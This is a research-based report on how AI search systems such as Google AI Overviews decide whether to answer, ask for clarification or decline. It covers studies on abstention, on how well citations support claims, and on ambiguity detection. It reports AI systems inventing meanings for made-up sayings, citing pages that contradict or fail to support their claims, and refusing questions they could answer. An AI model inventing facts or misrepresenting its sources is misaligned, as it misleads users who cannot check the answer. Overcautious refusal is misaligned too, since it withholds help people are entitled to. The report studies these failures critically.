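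Models also gave correct answers 35–62% of the time when the text was insufficient, so always declining would lose many correct answers. This reason to answer doesn't apply to made-up sayings, which have no correct meaning. Joren and colleagues did not test anything like them, and they left out the false-premise questions in one of their datasets. Under their definition, text can also be wrong and still count as sufficient, as the satire would if it gave a number of rocks to eat.

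All of those models now have several successors, but research from 2026, mostly on small open models, finds the same weakness and suggests that it depends on the kind of text the model receives. Chen and colleagues told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. In a typical example of the problem, the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, and the passages name the director and mention an award but give no birth date. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models on the same questions with different passages, and *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) included a test with passages on unrelated subjects.

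| What the passages contained | What the models did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| True statements on other subjects | Declined every time | *In RAG We Trust?* |
| No answer to the question | Answered at most 3% of the time | *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* |
| Related material without the necessary fact | Answered 40.0–99.3% of the time | Chen and colleagues |
| A fluent passage supporting a wrong answer | Answered 13.6–74.3% of the time | *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* |

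The studies used different models and questions, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the second and fourth rows come from the same questions, so the misleading passage likely caused the change. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. Models seem to decline quite readily when the search results are obviously irrelevant, but much less readily when they look relevant. A search for a made-up proverb probably returns text that looks relevant, such as pages about similar proverbs.

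A larger model may not solve this. Chen and colleagues asked a frontier model to judge whether sets of passages were sufficient. It rated a sufficient set higher than an insufficient one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model that is too cautious may also decline questions it could answer. In *In RAG We Trust?*, a model had learned that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it replied "Not enough information" when the search failed to find this. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that three models did worse with a fixed set of retrieved abstracts than with none, and that the two Qwen models among them declined more often when the right document was missing.

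AI Overviews can contradict the sources they link to. When someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction. A person who looks up a real regional saying could likewise be told there is no record of it, and would have little reason to doubt the answer.

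### How often do the links support the text?

Two audits from 2026 compared AI Overviews with the pages they cite. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews from their sample of trending searches into 98,020 separate claims. A language model then checked each claim against the full text of the cited pages. In a sample of 100 of its verdicts, human reviewers agreed with 98. Overall, 11.0% of claims lacked proper support:

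| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the cited text describes a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another page gives 2023) |

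The real figure could be lower because Xu and colleagues did not read the social media and video pages that some overviews cited. If those pages supported every claim counted as missing or contradicted in the overviews that cited them, the total would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers collected them.

The average overview makes about 13 claims, so even a low rate of unsupported claims affects many overviews. Only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. Choosing more credible websites might not help much, because Xu and colleagues found little connection between a source's credibility and how well it supported the claims.

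The other audit was the SimpleQA test that Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, ran for The New York Times. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google moved the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% in October 2025 to 56% in February 2026.

The links in an overview may do little to support its claims. One overview said Bob Marley's house became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of its links led to a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that gave no opening date, another to a travel blog with inexact information, and the last to a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

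Oumi found support for only 67% of individual claims, compared with 89% for Xu and colleagues. Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues searched each cited page in full, while Oumi used only the page's title, its address and the passage that Google's link pointed to. Oumi's audit would therefore find no support for a fact that appeared elsewhere on the page. The audits also used different questions and models as judges.

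Google complained that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on a smaller version, which Google has fact-checked, are within about 3% of their SimpleQA scores. This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't address Google's other complaint, that the questions don't reflect what people search for.

The accuracy results suggest that retrieval helps with factual questions. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and the company says overviews are more accurate than the model on its own. The 9% error rate Oumi found for overviews fits that claim, although the two tests may not be directly comparable.

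SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* reports that overviews invented definitions and linked to sources that didn't support them, and that Google responded that users can check information against multiple sources. That advice works best for questions with published answers. Someone who doubts the date of the Marley museum can find a newspaper from 1986, but someone who doubts the meaning of a made-up saying has nothing to check it against.

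### Why clear questions are a poor guide to unclear ones

The question "When was Bob Marley's home converted into a museum?" has one meaning and one correct answer, so the system only has to find a page with the date. But someone who types "Bob Marley house" may want the address, the ticket price or the history. An overview could get every fact right and still leave out the one the user needed. SimpleQA can't detect this mistake, because its questions state what the user wants to know.

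Oumi's method also doesn't count showing no overview as a success. When a search returned no overview, its program waited and tried again, up to several times. That is reasonable when every question has an answer. But for a made-up saying, showing no overview may be the best thing Google can do, and a test that repeated the search until an overview appeared would record only the failures.

Xu and colleagues' sample has a different limitation. They took their queries from Google Trends, which wouldn't include a phrase that one person has just invented, and they acknowledge that rare queries may be underrepresented. They also found that overviews appeared for 84.3% of searches that began with "how" but only 47.9% of those that began with "who". Their rates for popular searches may not hold for obscure ones.

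Their check for support doesn't require a correct answer, so researchers could run it on unclear queries too. But it would pass an accurate overview about the planet Mercury when the user meant the metal, and one that repeated the satire about eating rocks. In the overview for "never wash a rabbit in a cabbage", it would probably catch the false claim that people use this saying to give advice, but it would count that claim the same as any other. If the overview also made twelve well-supported claims about rabbits, it would score 92%, almost the same as the median overview in the sample.

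## Do models notice that a query is ambiguous, and do they ask?

A model given the query "mercury" might describe the planet to someone who wanted the metal. To avoid this, it has to notice that the query has several meanings, then either ask the user which one they meant or cover more than one. Researchers have tested whether models notice ambiguity and whether they ask about it, but mostly with full questions rather than keywords.

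### Real questions with more than one answer

Many of these tests use AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset of questions that people typed into Google. Its annotators looked for every plausible answer and rewrote each ambiguous question to spell out its different readings. One question is "Who made the song 'Total Eclipse of the Heart'?" The answer is Jim Steinman if "made" means "wrote and produced", but Bonnie Tyler if it means "first recorded". In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) note that over half of the questions in AmbigQA's source collection have several plausible answers, so even a question written as a full sentence is often ambiguous.

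In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) checked AmbigQA by hand and found that some of its labels are wrong. The dataset labels "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" as ambiguous, but it is just two questions in one. "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" is also labeled ambiguous, because the annotators added different years to their rewrites. Tang and colleagues built a corrected set of 100 questions but did not estimate how many labels in the full dataset are wrong.

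### Models answer and hardly ever ask

Su and Cardie took a random sample of 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which 575 were labeled ambiguous and 425 were clear. They tested six OpenAI models, two Claude models and two Qwen models. The models answered the questions and, in a separate setting, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5 nano, classified the responses by whether they contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran the tests with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question.

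Without the passages, seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest rate, at 85.7%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, and seven models did so on less than 1%. Refusals were also very rare.

Haiku also chose poorly when to ask. It asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions, a slightly higher rate than on the ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked less often but more selectively, on 2.3% of the ambiguous questions and 0.2% of the clear ones.

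GPT-5 nano's classifications are not fully reliable. It found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and no refusals. By those counts, at least 99.2% of the responses contained only an answer, but it put only 91.7% in that category. Even if every inconsistently classified response contained a clarifying question that GPT-5 nano missed, GPT-4.1 would have asked only about 8% of the time.

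A model can address the ambiguity without asking a question. "Jim Steinman wrote it and Bonnie Tyler recorded it" answers both readings of the question about the song, but Su and Cardie's categories would count it as a plain answer. Their instructions also told the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged questions. The results show that these models rarely asked, but not how often they chose one reading without saying so.

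### How much do the models know?

Su and Cardie found that GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 0.3% of ambiguous questions, but recognised 75.5% of them as ambiguous when asked whether they were. They describe the models as "knowing but not showing" and attribute the gap to training that rewards answers people find helpful.

But GPT-4.1 also called 51.8% of the clear questions ambiguous. As with the fake Persian sayings, a habit of giving one answer can look like skill, so a fairer score uses both accuracy rates:

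score = accuracy on ambiguous questions + accuracy on clear questions − 100%

A model that labels 70% of questions "ambiguous" at random will be right about 70% of the ambiguous questions and 30% of the clear ones, so its score will be 70 + 30 − 100 = 0. Any other rate also gives 0, because using the label more often raises accuracy on ambiguous questions and lowers it on clear ones by the same amount. A model that labels every question correctly would score 100.

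GPT-4.1 scores 75.5 + 48.2 − 100 = 23.7, and Qwen2.5-14B scores 69.7 + 31.8 − 100 = 1.5. Qwen recognised more than two-thirds of the ambiguous questions but was barely better than chance at telling them from clear ones. The table gives the scores for five of the models, calculated from Su and Cardie's accuracy rates:

| Model | Correct on ambiguous questions (%) | Correct on clear questions (%) | Score | Score with retrieved passages |
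|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 94.1 | 9.1 | 17.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 38.4 | 7.1 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 31.8 | 1.5 | 16.7 |

GPT-4 called nearly every question clear, while most of the other models tended to call questions ambiguous. Many models reached 60–80% accuracy on ambiguous questions, but even the best were much worse at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones than those scores suggest.

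If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for 434 of the 575 ambiguous questions, but also for 220 of the 425 clear ones. A third of its requests would have been unnecessary. Rarely asking is a poor policy for such a model, but asking every time it judges a question ambiguous would annoy users.

The true scores may be somewhat higher, because the wrong labels that Tang and colleagues found would lower the score of a model that judges well. The prompt may also have encouraged models to find ambiguity, since it listed several ways a question can be ambiguous, such as referring to different people or periods. Qwen did better when Su and Cardie replaced the clear questions with rewrites that spelled out a single reading. It judged 50.6% of the rewrites correctly, which would raise its score from 1.5 to 20.3.

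### Retrieved pages make models ask less

The tests with Wikipedia passages are closer to how a search product works. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Accuracy here means matching a reference answer, which might not be the answer a particular user wanted.

The passages also made the models ask clarifying questions less often. The average rate across the ten models fell from about 1.2% of ambiguous questions to 0.4%. Su and Cardie think models treat the passages as a sign that a question is answerable, rather than using them to look for other ways to interpret it.

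That explanation fits some of the results. With the passages, GPT-4o called fewer questions ambiguous, including ones that were. But the drop was larger for clear questions, so its score rose from 18.4 to 26.6. Scores rose for nine of the ten models, and the average went from about 12 to 21. The models became better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, even though they asked less often.

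Some of the clarifying questions that disappeared were unnecessary. With the passages, Haiku's rate of asking fell from 5.4% to 0.5% on clear questions, but only from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous ones, so it became more selective. Sonnet was already selective, and it almost stopped asking about ambiguous questions, which is harder to defend.

### A model can miss a reading it has never learned

A model may also miss a second reading because it doesn't know that reading exists. Tang and colleagues use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only one of the films has no alternative to offer.

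Tang and colleagues first spelled out each reading of a question and checked which answers each model could give. This let them separate missing knowledge from a failure to notice a reading. They then gave the model the original question and told it to list all the answers that could be correct. On their 100 corrected questions, GPT-5.5 listed exactly the answers it had shown it could give, with none missing or extra, only 35% of the time. This is a strict test, but it suggests that even a much newer model can miss a reading it is able to answer, even when told to list every correct answer.

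### Newer models that can search and ask

Su and Cardie tested models from 2025 or earlier. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 211 long questions, mostly in Chinese, that each required several searches. They made the questions ambiguous by replacing identifying details with descriptions that fitted several people or things, or by adding factual errors. Each question had about two such problems on average. At each step, a model could search, answer or ask a simulated user, who would give it a clue.

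These models asked for clarification far more often than those in Su and Cardie's study. The table shows results for four of them, with a neutral prompt before the slash and a prompt that warned about ambiguity after it. The detection score, out of 100, combines how many of the ambiguous points a model asked about with how many of its questions were necessary.

| Model | Questions per task | Detection score | Correct final answers (%) |
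|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 / 1.40 | 64.5 / 75.6 | 40.8 / 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 / 1.05 | 48.9 / 68.9 | 39.8 / 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.64 / 1.10 | 48.6 / 63.7 | 35.5 / 38.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.07 / 0.42 | 16.0 / 51.8 | 12.3 / 14.6 |

The higher rates don't prove that newer models ask more in ordinary use, because Tao and colleagues gave the models an explicit option to ask and used questions designed to need clarification. Even so, the models missed many of the ambiguous points. Gemini's accuracy was 40.8% with the ambiguity and 81.0% without it.

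The warning made models ask more, but their answers did not always improve. Claude's detection score rose by 20 points while its final accuracy fell slightly. Qwen hardly ever asked under the neutral prompt, although its few questions were usually good.

Asking worked better than searching more. Models resolved 93.4% of the ambiguous points when they searched and then asked, compared with 56.5% when they guessed without much searching and 51.9% when they searched heavily and then guessed. Tao and colleagues conclude that the models often had signs of several candidates but kept searching instead of asking.

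Part of the advantage of asking comes from the test's design, because the simulated user always had a clue that would resolve the ambiguity. A real user may not know the answer or may leave without replying. The gap between the two kinds of guessing is also weak evidence that searching does harm, since models may have searched more when a point was difficult.

Models detected factual errors more easily than descriptions that fitted several people or things. A false detail usually conflicts with the pages a search returns, but nothing on a good page about the planet Mercury would suggest that the user meant the metal.

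*InteractComp* (2025), another test of search models, has 210 questions that a model can't resolve without asking. It reports that search performance improved seven-fold over 15 months while the ability to interact with users stagnated. Tao and colleagues tested later models, but their questions are too different from those in *InteractComp* to show whether this has changed.

### Very short queries

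The closest evidence on keyword queries comes from words with several meanings. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define words such as "bat", with no context. They used a plain request, a request for simple language, and "Explain 'word' like I am 5 years old", with the word itself in place of "word". They counted the responses that gave several meanings, and those that either asked for context or mentioned that other meanings existed. These are the ranges across the five models:

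| Request | Gave several meanings | Asked for context or mentioned other meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain definition | 90–97% | 23–78% |
| Simple language | 61–82% | 5–26% |
| "Like I am 5 years old" | 9–33% | 0–10% |

When given the plain request, the models nearly always showed that the word was ambiguous, usually without asking the user to clarify. They could follow the familiar pattern of a dictionary entry, which lists several meanings for a word, but they have no such pattern for the question about who made a song.

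The models mostly stopped doing this when asked to explain the word to a child, so the style of answer requested can lead a model to leave out an ambiguity it can describe. This could matter for AI Overviews, which are meant to give the gist of a topic quickly, though Ellinger and colleagues tested simple answers rather than short ones. Telling the models that some words have more than one meaning generally helped, but it made GPT-4o mini's plain definitions less complete.

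Even this test is easier than a keyword query, because the question "What is the definition of 'bat'?" makes it clear that the user wants a definition. Someone who types only "bat" might want a picture, a shop or advice about an animal in the attic. None of these studies tested single words without instructions, and the models that Ellinger and colleagues used are now old.

### People seldom ask either

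Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) found in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* that people often don't ask what an ambiguous phrase means. They studied 100 Minecraft conversations in which one player, the architect, told another, the builder, how to assemble a structure out of coloured blocks.

The builders hardly ever asked about phrases that could refer to more than one thing. Many of these phrases were harmless, such as "that's perfect", where it made no difference what "that" meant. Others caused mistakes. When one architect told the builder to place blocks on each side of "the previous one", the builder guessed wrongly, corrected the work when the architect objected, and then asked, "like that?" At the same point in the conversation, a language model asked which of two things the phrase meant.

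Madge and colleagues then counted relevant questions about phrases that could refer to more than one thing in the block world. The people had asked none, and the models asked between zero and five. These counts don't show that models are generally more willing to ask than people, because the numbers are tiny, a single person judged which questions were relevant, and the models acting as builders were prompted to ask if an instruction was unclear.

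People did ask when they lacked information they needed for the task. A typical question was "What color blocks?" At least one request for clarification appeared in 77% of the conversations. People also often acted first and then checked whether they had done the right thing.

This partly justifies guessing in search products. If most people who type "mercury" want the planet, starting with the planet may be more useful than asking everyone what they mean. Users who meant something else can easily see that the guess was wrong.

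The excuse is weaker when the user can't see the mistake. An architect knows what the finished structure should look like, but someone who asks who made "Total Eclipse of the Heart" may not know that there are two answers. If the overview names only Jim Steinman, they could easily conclude that he sang it. The builders also often asked "like that?" after acting, which told the architect they had guessed. An overview that presents one reading as the only one gives the user no such warning. The builders also asked about missing details, so their behavior doesn't excuse giving general advice on thermometer disposal without asking where the user lives.

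## When should a search product answer, ask or decline?

If almost everyone who types "mercury" wants the planet, a search product should probably just describe the planet. If half of them want the metal, asking which they mean may save more trouble than it causes. How likely an interpretation must be before the product answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much a question would inconvenience the user.

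### A simple decision rule

A short calculation can illustrate the trade-off, although the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one costs L. Asking costs c, for the time and effort of replying, and then yields the right answer. Declining is worth 0. If p is the chance that the user meant the likeliest reading, the average values are:

answering = p − (1 − p) × L

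asking = 1 − c

Answering is therefore better than asking when:

p > 1 − c/(1 + L)

If a wrong answer costs 2 and a question costs 0.3, the threshold is 1 − 0.3/3, or 0.9.

| Chance that the likeliest reading is right | Value of answering | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.70 | Answer |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.70 | Either |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.70 | Ask |
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.70 | Ask |

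When the product's best guess has a 70% chance of being right, asking is still much better than guessing, because a wrong guess does twice as much harm as a right one does good. Declining is never the best choice here. It is worth 0, and asking is worth more than 0 whenever the inconvenience of the question is smaller than the benefit of a right answer.

An invented saying such as "Never lend mercury a ladder" has no established meaning, so any explanation that presents one is wrong and scores −2. Asking the user which meaning they intended doesn't help, because the user doesn't know of one either. The question would lower the score by 0.3, and the product would still have to decline or make something up. Declining immediately scores 0, the best available result. It may be worth more in practice, because a reply that no record of the saying was found tells the user something they may have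 wanted to know.

However, the product can't be certain that a saying is invented. Let q be the chance that the saying is real and the product explains it correctly. Explaining is worth q − (1 − q) × L, which is above 0 only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). If L is 2, the product should be more than two-thirds sure before it explains the saying. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests uses the same calculation. A dictionary entry for the exact phrase could easily raise q above two-thirds, but a few pages about ladders should not.

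The rule leaves out a good deal:

- The user may misunderstand the question or leave without replying, and the product may lack the fact even when the reading is clear.
- The product has to estimate p, which is difficult if it doesn't know all the readings.
- A reply can cover several readings at once.
- Some mistakes cost more than others, and an invented meaning is harder for the user to spot than a wrong reading.
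- On a results page, declining to write an overview still leaves the links. If those are useful, declining is worth more than 0, and the overview has to do better than the links to justify its place.

### Counting the answers a model can give

Tang and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't need probabilities. They count the different correct answers that a particular model can reliably give to a question. The model should decline if there are none, answer if there is one, and ask if there are two or more. Two readings with the same answer count once, since the user gets the same reply either way.

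Under this rule, two models may need to treat the same question differently. For example, if the question is who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, a model that can name the actor in both films should ask which film the user means, but a model that can name only Scarlett Johansson, from the 2016 film, should answer with her name.

To find out which answers a model can reliably give, Tang and colleagues developed a method called CircleClar:

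1. The model lists every answer that could be correct. It does this six times, and the program pools the lists.
2. For each answer in the pool, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits. For Sterling Holloway, it might ask who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film.
3. The model answers each rewritten question ten times.
4. The program keeps an answer if it comes up more often than any other and at least six times out of ten.

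This check is most useful for weaker models. On the corrected set of 100 ambiguous questions, GPT-5.4 mini made one list of possible answers for each question. On average, 60% of the answers on a list were correct and could be given reliably by the model. CircleClar raised this to 82% and found about as many of the correct answers. With GPT-5.5, CircleClar raised the figure only from 79% to 81%, and an adapted version of an earlier method was better at recovering the right set of answers.

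False extra answers lead to unnecessary questions. On 100 clear questions, GPT-5.4 mini's single list matched the right set 59% of the time, compared with 80% for CircleClar.

Tang and colleagues then tested the choice between answering, asking and declining. CircleClar performed best in most comparisons. Adding only the rule to the prompt brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to ask when a question was ambiguous. The models seem to benefit more from help working out which answers they can give than from the rule itself.

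One drawback of the rule for search is that it ignores how likely each reading is. A model that can describe both the planet and the metal would ask about "mercury" even if 95% of users wanted the planet. With the figures in the example above, asking would be a mistake. Under the same rule, a model that knows only one of the *Jungle Book* answers would give it, even to someone who meant the other film.

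CircleClar measures consistency, so its main weakness with made-up sayings is that a model can repeat the same error ten times, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. If a model always explains the badger saying as a warning about being fooled twice, that explanation could pass the check as the model's one reliable answer, and the product would then present a guess to the user.

### Why do a model's answers disagree?

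*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model answers the same question ten times, then sees all ten answers and chooses whether to answer, ask or decline. If the answers agree, it should give that answer. If they address different readings of the question, such as the rules in the United States and in Canada, it should ask. If they give conflicting facts about the same reading, the model is probably guessing and should decline.

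The study tested six models on 1,832 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real questions from Google searches. When a model asked for clarification, Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated the user and replied according to the intended reading. The tested model could then answer or, after another ten attempts, still decline.

By default, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only about 3% of questions. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the models. The last column covers three versions of the prompt.

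| Model | Ordinary answer | Intended reading spelled out | Told it may ask or decline | Also shown its ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 68.4–69.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 58.8–63.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.1 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 40.8–60.2 |

The gains in the last two columns look better than they are, because Baan and colleagues left out the questions that a model declined. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, then starts to decline 50, including 10 that it would have got right. It now answers 30 of the other 50 correctly, so its accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, but users get ten fewer right answers. The model also makes 40 fewer mistakes, so declining is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does less than a quarter as much.

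The second column of figures shows the results when the model was told exactly which reading the user meant, as it would be after a perfect clarifying question. This raised Gemini's accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and Qwen3 8B's by only 0.6. Qwen3 8B mostly lacked the facts, so asking its users what they meant would have wasted their time.

Even Gemini would gain little by asking a clarifying question every time. In the decision rule with L at 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth 3, so a gain of 9.6 points is worth about 0.29 per query. The rule subtracts 0.3 for each clarifying question. Only the ambiguous queries, a little over half of the total, can benefit from clarification, so if Gemini asked about those alone, each clarifying question would add about 0.5 before the subtraction. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the model is good at choosing when to ask.

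The models were not good at choosing when to ask. Of the questions Qwen3 14B asked about, 61.3% were ambiguous, but so were 53.7% of those it answered directly. Gemini chose better when it didn't see its ten answers. 76.7% of the questions it asked about were then ambiguous, compared with 63.9% when it did see them.

The models were much better at detecting when their answers were likely to be wrong. Qwen3 14B's ordinary answers were right 68.5% of the time on questions it chose to answer directly, 16.5% on those where it chose to ask for clarification and 12.2% on those it declined. But it could not distinguish errors caused by an unclear question from those caused by gaps in its own knowledge.

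This confusion sometimes led models to invent an ambiguity. When a model's ten answers named different actors for the same film character, it might ask which adaptation of the film the user meant, although the other adaptations did not exist. Baan and colleagues think such a question is arguably better than one of the wrong answers, but accept that it could confuse people. In a search product, it could also mislead them by implying that several adaptations exist.

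The same thing could happen with invented sayings. A model given both of Google's explanations of "the bicycle eats first" might ask which one the user meant, and either answer would treat the saying as real.

In their own comparison, Tang and colleagues found that in most settings this method did little better than always choosing the same action. They scored it by their own definition of when to ask, so the test was not neutral. Still, Baan and colleagues themselves conclude that it remains difficult to tell the two causes of disagreement apart.

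### Training models to stop when information is missing

Both of these methods leave the model itself unchanged. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, changed how models learn. They found that reasoning models usually notice missing information within the first quarter of their written reasoning, then carry on anyway. Their training reward penalises the part that comes after:

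reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × A − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

The score rewards a model for answering correctly, or abstaining when it should, and for stopping soon after its reasoning first mentions that something is missing. Suppose a model first mentions the gap in sentence 5 but writes 20 sentences. It scores 0.625 if it then abstains and 0.125 if it guesses. If it had stopped after sentence 6 and abstained, it would have scored about 0.92.

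Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models, with four to eight billion parameters, on a mixture of questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable. Many of these were school mathematics problems with a number removed. After training, the models' rate of correct abstention rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points in the main results, though the abstract gives 14.7%. Their reasoning was 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points.

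Rewarding correct responses alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so the efficiency penalty can't explain all of the improvement. A simple penalty for long reasoning lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 9 points. A model that learns only to be brief may stop before solving a problem it could have solved.

The study also adds to Kirichenko and colleagues' evidence that training a model to reason makes it worse at abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions and found a larger gap between answering and abstaining in the reasoning versions. But they did not test search queries, and all their prompts warned that information might be missing, whereas a search product would need to detect missing information without a warning.

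They also asked people to judge whether questions were answerable. The 83 participants who passed an attention check identified unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, and took about as long over them as over answerable ones. When people answered a question that lacked information, they might fill the gap from their own lives, for example by naming their own country's prime minister when the question didn't specify a country. Models were more likely to make up a typical number.

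A search product can fill some gaps in a query the way people do. If it already has the user's rough location, it can give the local rules for disposing of a mercury thermometer and say which place they apply to, without asking first.

### What a clarifying question costs the user

The cost of asking, c, depends on how people react to questions, and the best evidence comes from search engines that predate generated answers. By 2020, Bing was showing a clarification pane on some results pages. The pane contained a question and up to five answers to click, and it sat between the search box and the results. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied 74.6 million occasions on which Bing displayed one. They did not publish how often people clicked, only how each kind of query compared with the average:

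| Kind of query | Click rate (average = 1) |
|---|---|
| Written as a question | 1.58 |
| Not written as a question | 0.96 |
| One subject with several aspects | 1.52 |
| Ambiguous | 0.70 |

Users were less than half as likely to click on the clarification panes when the query was ambiguous as when it had one subject with several aspects. They also clicked more often when the query was longer. The panes were therefore clicked least often on short, ambiguous queries like "mercury", where asking seems most needed.

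Zamani and colleagues suggest that ambiguous queries often have one dominant meaning, which the top results already cover, so people skip the clarifying question. That supports guessing when one meaning is much more common than the others. But the click rate on a question is an imperfect measure of whether people needed it. Many people answered Bing's question "What version of Windows are you looking for?", but they clicked "Windows 10" over ten times as often as any other version, so Bing could have guessed what most of them would choose.

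The question "What are you trying to do?" did as much as 500% better than "Which ___ do you mean?". Bing used these questions for different queries, so the wording may not explain the difference.

When people did use the pane, dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower than for Bing searches overall. Zamani and colleagues counted a user as dissatisfied if they quickly left a page they had clicked on, or soon tried a similar query. They warn that the comparison is not fully representative, because Bing showed no pane for many queries. People who saw a useful option may also have been more likely to click.

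Users could easily ignore Bing's panes because the search results were still there underneath. In a chat, a question usually replaces the answer, so the user has to reply before getting anything. Questions that barely inconvenience users on a results page may therefore be more disruptive in AI Mode or a chatbot.

A pane also needs sensible options. According to *MIMICS* (2020), which describes a collection of Bing data, Bing generated its panes mainly from past searches and clicks, the content of pages, and a classification of things and their relations. A newly invented saying has no past searches or clicks, so such a system would have few sensible options to offer.

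Poor questions can be worse than none. Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, gave 89 people web search tasks, such as planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. One group searched normally, and the other saw a clarifying question with each search. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" A poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5:

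| Questions during the session | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| None | 3.33 |
| A poor one, later another poor one | 2.97 |
| A poor one, later a good one | 3.04 |
| A good one, later a poor one | 3.28 |
| A good one, later another good one | 3.33 |

People who saw good questions were only as satisfied as people who saw none, and a good question did little to make up for an earlier poor one. The differences in satisfaction were small compared with the spread of individual ratings. Sessions with questions took 115 to 123 seconds on average, compared with 67 without, and people in them found more relevant pages, but neither difference was statistically significant.

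This test was demanding because a new question appeared after every search or reply, and a single question might have bothered people less. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that good questions improved both satisfaction and search performance, but that poor and middling ones did harm. It concluded that showing no question may be better than showing a poor or middling one. The two studies disagree about how much good questions help, but both give a product reason not to ask when it can't write a good question.

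People seem willing to answer questions that help them. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), participants looking for a product answered between 11 and 21 questions on average, and most continued until they found it. Some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. But in *Online and Offline Evaluation in Search Clarification*, Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues think the limited success of clarifying questions in engaging users casts doubt on their overall usefulness. Shoppers with a particular product in mind may be more patient than people who type one word into a search box.

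The product study also found that 12–17% of the answers contradicted the description of the product people were looking for. The decision rule assumed that asking always yields the right answer, and this is a reason to relax that assumption. If asking leads to the right answer with probability s, and otherwise to a wrong one, the threshold for answering becomes:

p > s − c/(1 + L)

If s is 0.85 and the costs stay the same, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.75, so a product that is 80% sure should now answer rather than ask. The value of 0.85 is only an illustration, since one mistaken reply doesn't always lead to the wrong result.

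### How stakes and speed move the thresholds

The table shows how sure a product should be under the simple rule, which assumes that asking always works. The last column is for a phrase that may be invented, which the product can either explain or decline to explain.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer if the question costs 0.1 | Answer if it costs 0.3 | Answer if it costs 0.6 | Explain a possibly invented phrase |
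|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 93% | above 80% | above 60% | above 33% |
| 2 | above 97% | above 90% | above 80% | above 67% |
| 9 | above 99% | above 97% | above 94% | above 90% |

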